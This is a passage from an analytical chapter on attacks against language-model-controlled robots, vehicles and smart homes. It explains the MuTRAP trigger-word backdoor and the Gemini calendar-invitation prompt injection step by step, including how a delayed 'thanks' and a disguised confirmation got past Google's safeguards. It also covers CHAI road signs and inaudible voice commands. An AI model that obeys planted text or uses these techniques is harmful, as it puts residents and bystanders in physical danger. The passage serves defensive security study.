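In the next experiment, the user is the victim. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025) studied a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They presented the work in 2026 at IROS, a large robotics conference.

The attack in MuTRAP relies on a common way of adapting a model to a job. One large, general model sits on a central server and never changes. Each robot adds a *soft prompt*, a short list of numbers that goes in front of every request and steers the model towards, say, kitchen work. It works like a written instruction, but training produces it and a person can't read it. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the training examples. Some examples pair an ordinary household task with a sensible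 plan. Others add a trigger word to the same kind of task and pair it with a harmful plan. The soft prompt then steers the model towards harmful plans when the trigger word appears and sensible ones otherwise, with no change to the large model.

A robotics company might let this happen by hiring outside experts. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, team member Adnan Siraj Rakin points out that many such companies don't train their own models and may use one trained by a third party. The paper assumes the attacker also has access to the model's design and weights during training, which for an open-weight model means downloading them. Once the robot is in use, the attacker can reach only its input.

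The team tested seven open models, each with two triggers. With a trigger present, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. This measure gives partial credit, so a plan with only the first two of the three harmful steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand) would have scored two-thirds even though it hurts nobody. But every incomplete plan loses at least a third of a point, so even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

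Without a trigger, the models behaved normally, scoring at least 99.4% on keeping harmful steps out of ordinary plans. The team also simulated ordinary plans from five of the models for six household tasks. On average, each compromised model succeeded slightly more often than its clean counterpart, although results on individual tasks varied considerably in both directions. A buyer who tested the robot on normal work before accepting it would have no reason to suspect anything.

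An attacker who wants to avoid notice might prefer many triggers, so that no single word keeps appearing before an accident. The team therefore trained GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, with ten triggers. When they picked the words by hand, the least effective trigger scored 86.7%, and the model also produced the harmful plan for up to 71.6% of inputs that had an unrelated word in the trigger's place. When an algorithm chose the words, the least effective trigger scored 97.5% and these false activations fell to 2.5%. In another test, different triggers produced different harmful plans, and each scored 99.1%.

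The demonstration on a real robot used an arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a plastic hand on a table. The robot was asked to serve an apple. When the request contained the trigger, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved it toward the hand. The team reports neither the number of trials nor a success rate for the physical robot, so the demonstration shows that such a plan can run on real hardware, but not how reliably.

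All the tests used household tasks, and the team couldn't test proprietary models because it had no access to them. This limits what the results imply for current products, because most robotics companies, according to Robey and colleagues, use proprietary models over the internet. The threat is most immediate for a company that adapts an open model with outside help.

The supplier also needs an accomplice or a second way to reach the robot, because somebody has to present the trigger to it. In the tests, the trigger was always part of the request itself. It is an open question whether a trigger in an email or on a sign would work, but a designer would be unwise to rule it out. Al Nahian and colleagues leave defences to other work, including PROTEA, a plan checker from the same university.

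### Attacks, accidents and model errors

Many dangerous outcomes need no attacker. Suppose a resident comes home to find that an electric heater has been running at full power all day. There are several possible explanations:

- A former partner turned it on through an account that still worked. This is an attack.
- The resident copied a heating schedule from a web forum into the assistant, and a stranger had added a line to it. This is also an attack, and the resident is an unwitting user who delivered it.
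- The resident asked the assistant to keep the room warm until they got back, and then missed a train. This is an accident. The system did as the resident asked, and nobody meant any harm.
- The resident asked for a warm bathroom and the model chose the wrong heater. This is a model error.
- The model read a forecast of frost and turned on the heater to protect the pipes, which nobody had asked for. Here the model exceeded its instructions.

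In all five cases the heater receives a correctly formed command. Nagaraja and colleagues put malicious and unwitting users in a single class, and distrust the model's output whether an attacker influenced it or it is just wrong. This is sensible for designing the last check before the heater, because a limit on running time works whatever caused the command.

Designers have to separate errors and accidents from attacks when they estimate how often something will happen. Testing can measure the rate of errors and accidents in normal use. If a model chooses the wrong device once in 10,000 requests and a household makes 30 requests a day, the household can expect about one such error a year. An attacker who finds a sentence that produces the error can cause it every time and choose when it happens. A low error rate in testing is therefore poor evidence that the system can resist attacks, even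 though it is good evidence that accidents will be rare.

The categories can also overlap. Robey and colleagues conclude that robots controlled by language models are unsafe even when nobody is trying to trick them. That goes slightly beyond their experiments, in which every request came from a researcher who wanted the harmful result. But the robots often obeyed a plain description of a movement, and they would presumably have obeyed an innocent person who used the same words without noticing who was in the way. A model can also exceed its instructions during an attack. After the team jailbroke their Jackal and asked it to look for weapons, it also suggested how someone could use desks and chairs to hit people. With the badly chosen triggers in MuTRAP, an innocent user could set off a supplier's attack by saying an unrelated word, and an investigator would probably attribute it to model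 error.

In a home, this uncertainty favours the abuser. According to interviews by Stephenson and colleagues, victims already struggle to prove abuse through connected devices, partly because the devices rarely show any sign of it. When a language model controls the heating, an abusive partner can also blame the model for changes they requested, and the excuse is believable because models do make unwanted changes by mistake. A record of who made each request, and what else was in the prompt, would help to show whether the partner or the model was responsible. But if the partner who installed the system controls that record, they can delete the evidence and read everything the other residents have asked.

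## Instructions hidden in messages and calendar invitations

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger can control devices in a home just by sending a message, without an account on the system, a view of the room or physical access to the devices. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, sent Google Calendar invitations to an account that used Gemini, Google's assistant. Gemini then operated shutters, a boiler and lights.

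The researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts, so no outsider's home was at risk. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that in a Tel Aviv flat the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up together, and the boiler came on. The paper describes this as opening the windows. It rates the effect on privacy as critical, because someone could photograph the resident at home, and the effect on safety as severe, because a burglar could climb in. If only the shutters moved, the safety rating is too high. Raising a shutter exposes the room to view and removes one obstacle for a burglar, but the window behind it may still be closed.

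### From an invitation to a shutter

Gemini, as Nassi and colleagues tested it, had a main language model and several *agents*, components that each had the tools for one service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. The main model was the orchestrator. It worked out which agents a request needed, ran them and wrote the reply. The attack went through this system in five steps:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. They were in plain English, laid out so that the list of events seemed to have ended and a new command to have begun.
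2. Google Calendar added the event to the victim's calendar. Nothing else happened yet.
3. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator ran the calendar agent, which returned the titles, including the planted one.
4. The orchestrator treated that title as an instruction. The instruction was to wait until the user next said something like "thanks", and then to use Google Home.
5. The user thanked Gemini for the list. The orchestrator ran the home agent, which sent the shutters an ordinary command to open.

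The failure was in step 4, where the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction from the user. The calendar agent had fetched the right events, and the home agent carried out a well-formed request.

According to Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices*, the on-screen list shows only five events and puts the rest behind a button, while Gemini processes them all. An attacker can therefore send six invitations and put the instructions in the title of the last one, where a user is less likely to notice them.

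The paper gives no attack success rates. Its videos show that each attack on a household device worked at least once, but a designer can't tell from them how often it would work.

### Why isolating the agents did not prevent the attack

Google had anticipated that an agent might read hostile text, and Gemini had two rules to limit the damage. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent. Each agent also kept its working context private and returned only its output to the orchestrator. In theory, these rules meant that hostile text in a calendar could disrupt only the calendar.

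The planted title got past both rules because it was part of the calendar agent's output. The user had asked what was on their calendar, and the orchestrator needed the event titles to answer. Once the planted title was in the orchestrator's context, it could influence the orchestrator, which was the only component allowed to start all the others.

Isolation still has some value, since it keeps an agent that has read a hostile email from seeing what another agent is working on. Nassi and colleagues propose it as one remedy, but the form they describe, with agents sharing only their output, is almost what Gemini already had. Their own attack shows that this is not enough by itself. A designer could go further and have ordinary software display the titles without passing them to the orchestrator. But the assistant then couldn't answer questions like "which of these meetings is about the mortgage?",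 which are the reason for using a language model.

### What the delay achieved

The attack depended on waiting for a "thanks". Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found the reason in late 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. As Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* explains, the assistant would not open the user's emails or documents in the same turn (one user message and the reply to it) in which it had read untrusted material. Rehberger therefore planted in an email an instruction that applied to the user's next request. Gemini then searched the user's files and printed the contents of a document. He reported this to Google that November, about 15 months before Nassi and colleagues reported their own attacks.

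The rule blocked tools only during the turn in which the untrusted text arrived. When the user said "thanks", the newest message came from the user, so the tools were available again. The planted title was still in the prompt, because a model's input includes the whole conversation so far. Nassi and colleagues used this gap to reach Google Home.

The delay probably also makes the attack harder for the victim to understand. The shutters move after a polite, apparently normal exchange, and someone who hears the boiler start has little reason to connect it to an invitation that arrived last week.

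With this method, the attacker cannot control the timing. The shutters open when the user thanks the assistant, which could be while the user is standing next to them. A burglar could not use it to schedule the shutters to open at three in the morning. However, someone at the office who asks their phone about the afternoon's meetings could unknowingly open the shutters of an empty flat.

### Five classes of threat

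Nassi and colleagues sort the threats to Gemini's users into five classes, according to what the planted text manages to affect:

- **Short-term context poisoning:** The text changes what Gemini does in one conversation, for example by making it read out abuse or an advertisement.
- **Long-term memory poisoning:** The text gets into the information that Gemini saves about the user, and so affects later conversations too.
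- **Tool misuse:** The agent that fetched the text does something harmful with its own tools, as when the calendar agent deletes a meeting.
- **Automatic agent invocation:** Text that one agent fetched leads the orchestrator to run a different agent, which is how the shutters opened.
- **Automatic app invocation:** Gemini opens another app on an Android phone, such as Zoom, which then streams video of the user to the attacker.

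An attacker uses the first class to reach the other four. The paper lists 14 outcomes across the five classes, three of which involve household devices. That count is slightly generous, because the sections on phishing and self-spreading email describe what an attacker could do with techniques shown elsewhere in the paper, and for long-term memory the researchers rely on Rehberger's earlier work.

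Some attacks would interest a burglar even though they don't physically move anything. In one test, Gemini opened a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, so whoever ran the website could read them. In another, the web request revealed the phone's approximate location. A thief may find it more useful to know that a family is at the airport than to be able to raise a shutter.

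### What the attacker needs

Nassi and colleagues write that an attacker needs only the victim's email address. That is roughly true for making Gemini say something unpleasant, but attacking a home requires more.

An attacker can easily get someone's email address, since people give theirs to shops, schools and strangers. The calendar's settings matter more. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options: add invitations from everyone, add them only if the sender is known, or add them only after the user responds to the email. Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had used an email subject or a document title instead of an invitation. This does not fully answer Wen's objection, because all three attacks on household devices in the paper used invitations.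 But an email subject could probably reach the home agent too, since one did get Gemini to open Zoom, which also required the orchestrator to run a second agent.

It isn't clear which setting most people have. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes a default that automatically adds events only from people the user has dealt with before. Fernando Figueiredo writes in a help page for the scheduling service Zeeg that this is the default for some users. For workplaces, a Google announcement republished by Note describes a new administrator control, due from August 2026, whose starting value is "From everyone". The default may well depend on the type of account, so a threat model for a particular household should be based on the setting actually in use there.

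The stricter setting also protects less than it seems to. Google counts a sender as known if they are in the user's contacts, belong to the same organisation or have interacted with the user before. The setting therefore blocks strangers but admits the people most likely to have a personal motive, such as a former partner or a colleague with a grudge. Changing the setting affects only new invitations, so any already in the calendar stay there. When Google keeps an event off the calendar, the invitation still arrives as an email, which Gemini may also read.

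The attacker also has to know or guess which devices the household has connected to Google Home. The paper doesn't account for this when it scores how likely each attack is. A stranger could guess that a home has lights, but a guess that it has motorised shutters is less likely to be right. A former resident would not need to guess. If only lamps are connected, the attacker can do little more than switch them on. The researchers did not test a door lock, although they list locks among the devices that the home agent can control.

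Finally, the user has to ask Gemini about their events and then reply. Nassi and colleagues argue that this requires almost no help from the victim because people check their meetings or emails several times a day, but they offer no data on how many people do so by asking Gemini. The attack never starts if the person opens the calendar themselves. However, an attacker loses nothing by waiting and can send the same invitation to another thousand people with hardly any extra work.

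Together, these conditions make the method a poor way to open shutters across a city. They are much less of an obstacle to someone who is targeting a particular person and has been inside that person's home.

### Disclosure and Google's reply

The researchers reported their findings, with videos, to Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, and the researchers agreed. They presented the work that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

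On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include a statement in the paper. In it, Google thanks them, lists new defences such as extra confirmations for sensitive actions, and says the paper "detailed theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques". The word "theoretical" is hard to reconcile with videos of an invitation switching on a boiler, or with Google's longer response in the paper's appendix, which credits the researchers with helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Perhaps Google meant that nobody had used the techniques against a customer. That may be true, but the researchers' claim was about what the product allowed.

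Google also said that its testers had rerun the original attacks, along with many variations, and that the defences had blocked them. One of the same researchers soon found a way around the defences.

### Phone notifications after the fixes

SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair again operated household devices through Gemini, this time by sending a message to the victim's phone. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and text messaging. Anyone who can trigger a notification on the phone can therefore insert text into the user's conversation with Gemini, whatever the calendar's settings are.

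After Google's fixes, Gemini refused every time Yair planted a delayed instruction like those of 2025. He noticed that a plain "yes" from the user would still open the window if Gemini had just asked whether to open it. He inferred that a new check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission.

Yair's attack satisfied that check without the user's knowledge. He got Gemini to ask a harmless question along with one about the window, which was in a form that the user would not hear or would not understand. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the system treated the answer as permission to open the window. SafeBreach lists connected windows, a boiler and lights among the appliances that an attacker could control this way.

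This result shows how asking the user first, the obvious remedy for the calendar attack, can fail. A confirmation protects people only if they know what they are agreeing to, and here the written record of the conversation differed from what the person heard. Voice assistants are especially exposed because a person who is driving or cooking will answer without looking at the screen, and Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question.

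Yair also got Gemini to announce an invented message as though it came from one of the user's real contacts. In SafeBreach's example, a manager asks for some documents, but a false message from a spouse asking the resident to leave the back door unlocked would work the same way. This attack needs no access to devices. Limits on the home agent would not prevent it, because the resident would do by hand what the attacker could not do through the assistant.

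SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that it had blocked the technique by improving its content classifier, a program that screens text for signs of an attack. Yair doubts that such fixes can last while a single model receives both the system's instructions and other people's text. He works for a company that sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But within weeks of Black Hat, he got past defences that Google had described as thoroughly tested.

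### Other assistants and confirmed crimes

Both sets of attacks on household devices used Gemini on a phone. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public demonstration of a hidden message operating a device through Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Home Assistant. However, each owner connects Home Assistant differently, and a failure in one home could easily go unpublished. The lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that these products are safe, since the same kind of attack could work on any assistant that both reads other people's messages and controls devices.

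An attacker could also hide instructions in web pages or public listings, without knowing anyone's email address. Nassi and colleagues warn that instructions placed in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps would reach anyone nearby who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat. They did not test this.

There is no confirmed case of a criminal operating a household device with hidden instructions. Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the calendar flaws, and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". The Hacker News (2026) and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* both report no evidence that anyone had used the notification attack. Google is well placed to look for such attacks in its own records, but it has an interest in finding none. Households would struggle to notice an attack, because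 a boiler that comes on by itself looks like a fault.

Criminals already use calendar invitations for phishing. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, told staff at Brown University that unwanted invitations were getting past the university's security filters as part of a global increase in "calendar phishing". The university responded by changing its default invitation setting from "From everyone" to known senders only. These invitations link to fake login pages and deceive the person reading the calendar, with no assistant involved.

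A gang that sends such invitations in bulk could easily add instructions for an assistant, but it has no reason to. It can sell stolen passwords but would earn nothing by raising a shutter in another country. The more likely attacker is someone who knows the victim and wants to frighten them or get into their home. The victim may never learn that an invitation was the cause, and a security company is unlikely to hear about the attack.

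## Instructions written where a camera can see them

A printed notice can carry instructions to any robot, drone or vehicle that sends its camera images to a vision-language model, and it can stay in place until the target passes.

The meaning of a sign in the camera's view can influence the model's answer much as typed words would, because the model processes pictures and text together. Its vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, another part turns the words of the prompt into numbers of the same kind, and the language model computes its answer from both. Unless the designer has added separate text-recognition software, the sign's words never exist as text outside the model, so a filter that screens incoming messages cannot check them.

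### Reading a sign and misreading one

Researchers could fool cameras with printed paper long before anyone connected a language model to a vehicle, but those attacks did not use written instructions. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a typical example. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of it. The bars mean nothing to a person, but an algorithm had designed them to push image classifiers, programs that choose a label from a fixed list, towards the wrong label. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and gave the photographs to four classifiers. Only 6 of the 16 answers were correct.

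When a written instruction redirects a robot, the model has usually read it correctly, and its mistake is obeying someone who has no authority to give it orders.

Better perception helps against altered signs but may make models more vulnerable to written instructions. With improved training, the classifiers identified the altered speed-limit sign in 12 of the 16 photographs. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the models most resistant to written instructions, and they suspect this is because it was worse at reading text in images. Their attacks on it succeeded in 16% to 35% of simulated trials, compared with more than 70% for most of the other models.

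### How the CHAI experiment worked

The most detailed study of signs aimed at vehicles is by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, which is also the name of their attack. They assume that the attacker can show text to the camera but cannot touch the vehicle, hack it or alter the camera feed. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights, but can send test images to the same model and see its answers. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

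The team call this a black-box attack, but it is closer to grey-box by the definitions of Huang and colleagues, because the attacker knows part of the system's design. It is still reasonable to assume the attacker has this knowledge, since companies sometimes publish these instructions, and Robey and colleagues got a robot dog to recite its own.

CHAI designs a sign in two stages. First, a separate language model proposes short phrases and uses the target model's responses to choose the next ones. Then an optimisation program searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images, because an attacker seldom knows exactly what the camera will see.

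The team applied the method to three tasks:

- **Drone landing:** The model chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** A research system called DriveLM takes six camera views, answers a series of questions about the scene and chooses an action, such as braking. The attacker tries to make it choose an unsafe action, such as driving on while pedestrians cross.
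- **Tracking:** Drone software called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car, and the attacker labels an ordinary car as that one.

For comparison, they adapted *SceneTAP*, an earlier method by Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024). SceneTAP designs new text for each image to change the answer to a question about it. It uses a language model to choose a plausible wrong answer, decide where to put the words, and blend them into the scene.

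The table shows the attack success rate on the images the team used to design the signs. The column without a sign shows how often the model chose the attacker's preferred answer by mistake.

| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 72.75% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% |
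| Driving | InternVL | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 92.00% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% |

InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, already made many driving mistakes when no sign was present, so CHAI raised its mistake rate by only about 25 percentage points, compared with about 76 for GPT-4o.

The comparison with SceneTAP somewhat favours CHAI, because SceneTAP was designed for a different purpose and cannot try other words if its first choice fails. But SceneTAP's limits would also matter to a real attacker. A CHAI sign tuned to a single view of the roofs worked on 84.35% of the images it was made for but only 48.44% of new ones. Signs tuned to many views kept almost all their effect on GPT-4o, with success rates on new images of 71.38% for landing, 81.92% for driving and 91.00% for tracking.

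Wording mattered more than appearance. On the landing task, a poor phrase in optimised colours worked on GPT-4o 6.30% of the time. A good phrase worked 25.50% of the time in plain colours and 72.75% in optimised colours. On the tracking task, a good phrase in plain colours worked 86.54% of the time. A model that ignores a handwritten sign may still follow the same words in another colour.

The tracking result is the highest, but it is the weakest evidence that models obey signs, because the sign gives no order. It puts a false name on a car, which might also fool a police officer watching from a distance. Driving is a clearer test, since no sensible driver would move towards people on a crossing because of a printed notice.

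Burbano and colleagues also tried an older kind of attack, a patch of meaningless colours, on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image worked 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. They used a different model for this test, so the figures don't show exactly how much better words work. But a patch that fills most of the view would be hard to hide, while a small printed sign would attract little attention. The team also got DriveLM to turn left with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a passer-by who speaks only English might not understand what the sign is for.

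### Printed signs and a small vehicle

The next test used a small robotic vehicle in a corridor. The team placed a second vehicle in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They also printed signs meant to make the model drive on. Without a sign, GPT-4o made the dangerous decision 4.28% of the time. With a sign on the vehicle in front, the rate was 87.76%, and with a sign at the side it was 92.50%. The signs had less effect on InternVL, whose rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.14% with the sign at the side.

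In its explanation of one of these decisions, GPT-4o described the vehicle in front and the sign attached to it, and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe, and chose to proceed. A model's written explanation is not a dependable record of how it reached a decision, but this one shows that the model had the information it needed to stop. A better camera or more accurate obstacle recognition would therefore not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

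To measure the rates, the team took photographs from the vehicle's position, with different lighting and sign placements, and counted the model's decisions. A rate of 87.76% therefore doesn't mean that the vehicle crashed that often. The figures leave out anything that might have overruled the model, such as a distance sensor that applies the brakes, and the possibility that the model's decision would change as the vehicle got closer.

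A simulated drone flight covers more of the sequence, since the drone acted on the model's decisions as its view changed. The drone had to land on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the other roof in 92% of runs when a CHAI sign was placed there. This shows that the attack can survive changes in height, angle and light. However, every run used the same route and two roofs, so the result is poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed over a real city.

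### Plainer signs and newer models

CHAI tested two models, both from 2024, and its signs took many trials to design. Three studies from 2026 tested attacks that took less effort or targeted somewhat newer models, but none used a model released in 2026.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used ordinary printed notes with no optimisation. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked each model to plan how a robot arm should sort them. A note near the baskets was meant to make the model put an item in the wrong basket. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never had this effect.

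Success rates varied widely between notes. Those that looked like ordinary labels for a basket never worked. Those that claimed to come from an operator, a system update or a safety procedure worked on GPT-4o and Gemini between 57% and 80% of the time, depending on how the researchers had phrased the robot's task. Notes worked more often when the real operator gave fuller instructions. The success rate on Gemini rose from 21.3% with a simple command to 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, partly because notes could then replace the rule.

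The study ran 1,800 attack trials on each model, but these were 180 combinations of note, command and layout, each repeated ten times. The models were set to vary their answers as little as possible, so the trials provide less evidence than 1,800 different combinations would. The models also planned from photographs, and the worst outcome was that a plastic banana was put in the wrong basket.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. As in CHAI's collision example, the models were following the writing openly. When attacks on Qwen failed, about four-fifths of its explanations didn't mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen was paying less attention to the text, and warn that a more noticeable sign might work better. The explanations were brief, so Qwen may sometimes have read a note without mentioning it. Either way, a low attack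 success rate with small notes is not good evidence that a model can judge who is entitled to give it orders.

Ling and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't know what the user has asked for, so the sign has to work for many possible requests. They tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and ran six of them on a small ground vehicle that followed navigation requests. The attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, where success meant that the model's output contained a target word from the sign. This test is loose for questions about a scene, because a model could repeat the word while rejecting the instruction, but it is stricter for navigation, where the model had to output one of a few permitted actions.

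In their tests, signs also worked less often when the camera had a poorer view of them. With GPT-4o on the vehicle, the success rate was 93% at one metre and 36% at five. It fell to 12% when the camera saw the sign at an angle of 60 degrees, and to 30% when the image was badly blurred. These limits are obstacles for an attacker who wants to redirect a fast car from the roadside, but they matter much less for a slow delivery robot, which will come closer to the sign by itself.

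Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding small white text to the corner of a photograph. All but the models worst at reading text could transcribe most of it when asked, but they often ignored it when planning. In one set of tests without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, while GPT-4o followed 8% and 65% respectively. These figures seem to come from image-editing tasks, in which a helpful text might be a copyright warning, so they are weak evidence about driving. Chang and colleagues report that models planning household tasks were more vulnerable to misleading text than those editing images.

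GPT-5's result is encouraging only for machines that never need to read signs. It also comes from a test that used plain text in a corner of the picture. Nobody in these studies ran a search like CHAI's against GPT-5, so it is unclear how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

### What the evidence says about commercial vehicles

None of these studies attacked a commercial car, delivery robot or drone. DriveLM is a research system, and the moving vehicles were small laboratory platforms. Burbano and colleagues justify using general-purpose models by noting that some commercial drone controllers let owners install them. That makes the attack plausible for a drone set up this way, but it doesn't show that any particular product is vulnerable.

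A commercial car may not let a language model decide when to brake. Ling and colleagues write that such models are still too slow for the parts of a driving system that have to react immediately, and that developers mostly use them alongside those parts, for example to describe a scene or explain a decision. A sign that changed a description would do no direct harm. If the model chooses the route or decides how to handle an unusual obstacle, an attacker could affect the journey, but would also have to get past the sensors and rules that control the brakes.

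*ReasonBreak* (2026) tests Alpamayo 1.5, a specialised driving model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path for the car. Small, realistic changes to the text of its navigation commands altered its reasoning in roughly 43% to 63% of attempts, depending on which part of the reasoning the attack targeted. Text can therefore mislead a specialised driving model as well as a general one. However, the altered text arrived as a typed command, so the result doesn't show that the model would respond to a roadside poster in the same way.

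For these reasons, a threat model for a commercial vehicle should include signs but should not use CHAI's percentages. To get its own figures, the manufacturer would have to test the complete vehicle with its normal braking system active and count how often signs change what the vehicle does.

The same caution applies in a home, where most of the missing tests are of doorbells and indoor cameras. A doorbell camera faces the street and records whatever visitors hold up to it. If an assistant analyses those images and can also unlock the door, a visitor might be able to control it with instructions written on a card, as a stranger controlled Gemini with a calendar invitation. If the assistant can only describe the visitor, a sign could still make the description false. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines that kind of risk in smart glasses, which have no motors but can mislead the wearer into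 a dangerous action.

### When a machine should obey a sign

The simplest defence is to stop the model from reading signs. Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find writing in each photograph and cover it with a plain colour, after which none of their attacks worked. But a robot that cannot read cannot find a parcel by its label, and is dangerous if it has to pick out the right medicine.

Obeying road signs is part of driving safely, but not every sign should be obeyed. Chang and colleagues give the example of three signs that all tell a vehicle to turn right. One directs it around a roadblock, one is for a car park unrelated to its journey, and one would send it over a cliff. The signs have identical wording, which doesn't show who put them up or why.

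In the case studies, models sometimes obeyed irrelevant text and sometimes ignored relevant warnings. In an edited street photograph, an advertisement with an arrow made the model turn when the user had asked it to drive ahead. In another, the model drove past a road closure notice. A robot arm controlled by GPT-4o picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet, but refused a harmless request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. Another case study repeated CHAI's rooftop attack on a Qwen model, which chose the roof with people on it. These are single examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

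Human drivers can be fooled too, since pranksters can move road signs and criminals can buy high-visibility jackets, so it would be unfair to expect a machine never to fall for a convincing fake. But people also use clues that the tested models mostly failed to use, such as whether a notice looks official, whether it makes sense in that place, and whether following it would hurt somebody. A fake sign that works on one vehicle may also work on every other vehicle running the same language model, even though it may not fool the next human driver.

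Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all the writing in the image. The second compares this writing with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies it as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of misleading text to an average of about 2.5%, while most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. In the image-editing tests, a filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every helpful instruction as well as every misleading one.

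The design makes three calls in a row, which may take too long in a moving car. If the second call classifies a sign as helpful, the planner follows the sign instead of the user's request, so an attacker who gets past that one decision gains full control of the plan. The judge is also a language model reading the attacker's words, and the tests didn't include an attacker who had studied its rules and written a sign to satisfy them.

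A stricter rule would let signs make a machine more cautious but never less. For example, a vehicle could stop for a road-closed notice but could not ignore a pedestrian because a notice told it to. If the vehicle detected people and obstacles reliably, the rule would block CHAI's attacks on driving and landing. It would not stop a thief from halting a delivery robot with a false warning. The rule also fails at some roadworks, where a worker may need to wave traffic past a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. Burbano and colleagues say autonomous vehicles already struggle with such workers, and cite a report of a Waymo taxi that could not interpret a worker's hand signals.

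A machine also cannot check every sign against what it sees. The people on the crowded roof in CHAI were visible, so the model had grounds to reject a claim that it was safe to land there. But a camera cannot see that a bridge around the corner has collapsed or that paint is wet. People put up signs to warn others of such things, so the signs that are hardest to verify are often the most important to obey.

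This problem is easier to manage in a home than on a public road. Burbano and colleagues note that a device can require proof of identity when only a few known people may give it orders, as in a household, but not when it must deal with strangers in the street. A household robot often has to read text, but it seldom needs to follow instructions in that text. If a resident asks for the blue box of tablets, the robot needs to read the name on the label, but no other writing on the shelf should change where the robot goes.

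## Instructions in sound, sensor readings and stored memory

Microphones, range sensors and an assistant's saved notes can carry an attacker's words or data to the model. Designers can easily leave these channels out of a threat model because none of them looks like a message from outside.

### Any voice in range

In January 2017 a television presenter repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and Alexa devices in viewers' homes reportedly placed orders too. Nobody had planned an attack, but the devices detected their wake word, the name that tells an assistant to start listening, and did not check who was speaking.

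Researchers soon showed that attackers could give commands that people in the room couldn't hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. Microphone circuits distort these signals in a way that recovers the original speech, which the assistant then obeys. The attack worked on Siri, Alexa and several other assistants, and on an Audi's navigation system.

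*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) puts the range of that method at under two metres and reports reaching 110 metres with a laser. Microphones respond to light of varying brightness as though it were sound, so the team could send a command through a closed window. They showed that an attacker could unlock a front door, open a garage, and start some cars linked to the owner's Google account. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and a similar device to study beforehand.

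These results describe products from before 2020, and current ones may behave differently, but the design mistake is still worth knowing. Manufacturers treated anyone close enough to speak to the device as a legitimate user and relied on walls and locked doors to keep everyone else away. That never protected a resident from a guest or partner, and the laser attack showed that it could also fail against a stranger.

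### What a language model adds

Older assistants typically had to match a sentence to a preset command, so an oddly phrased request did nothing. A language model can act on almost any phrasing. Home Assistant sends the model only the sentences that match no fixed phrase.

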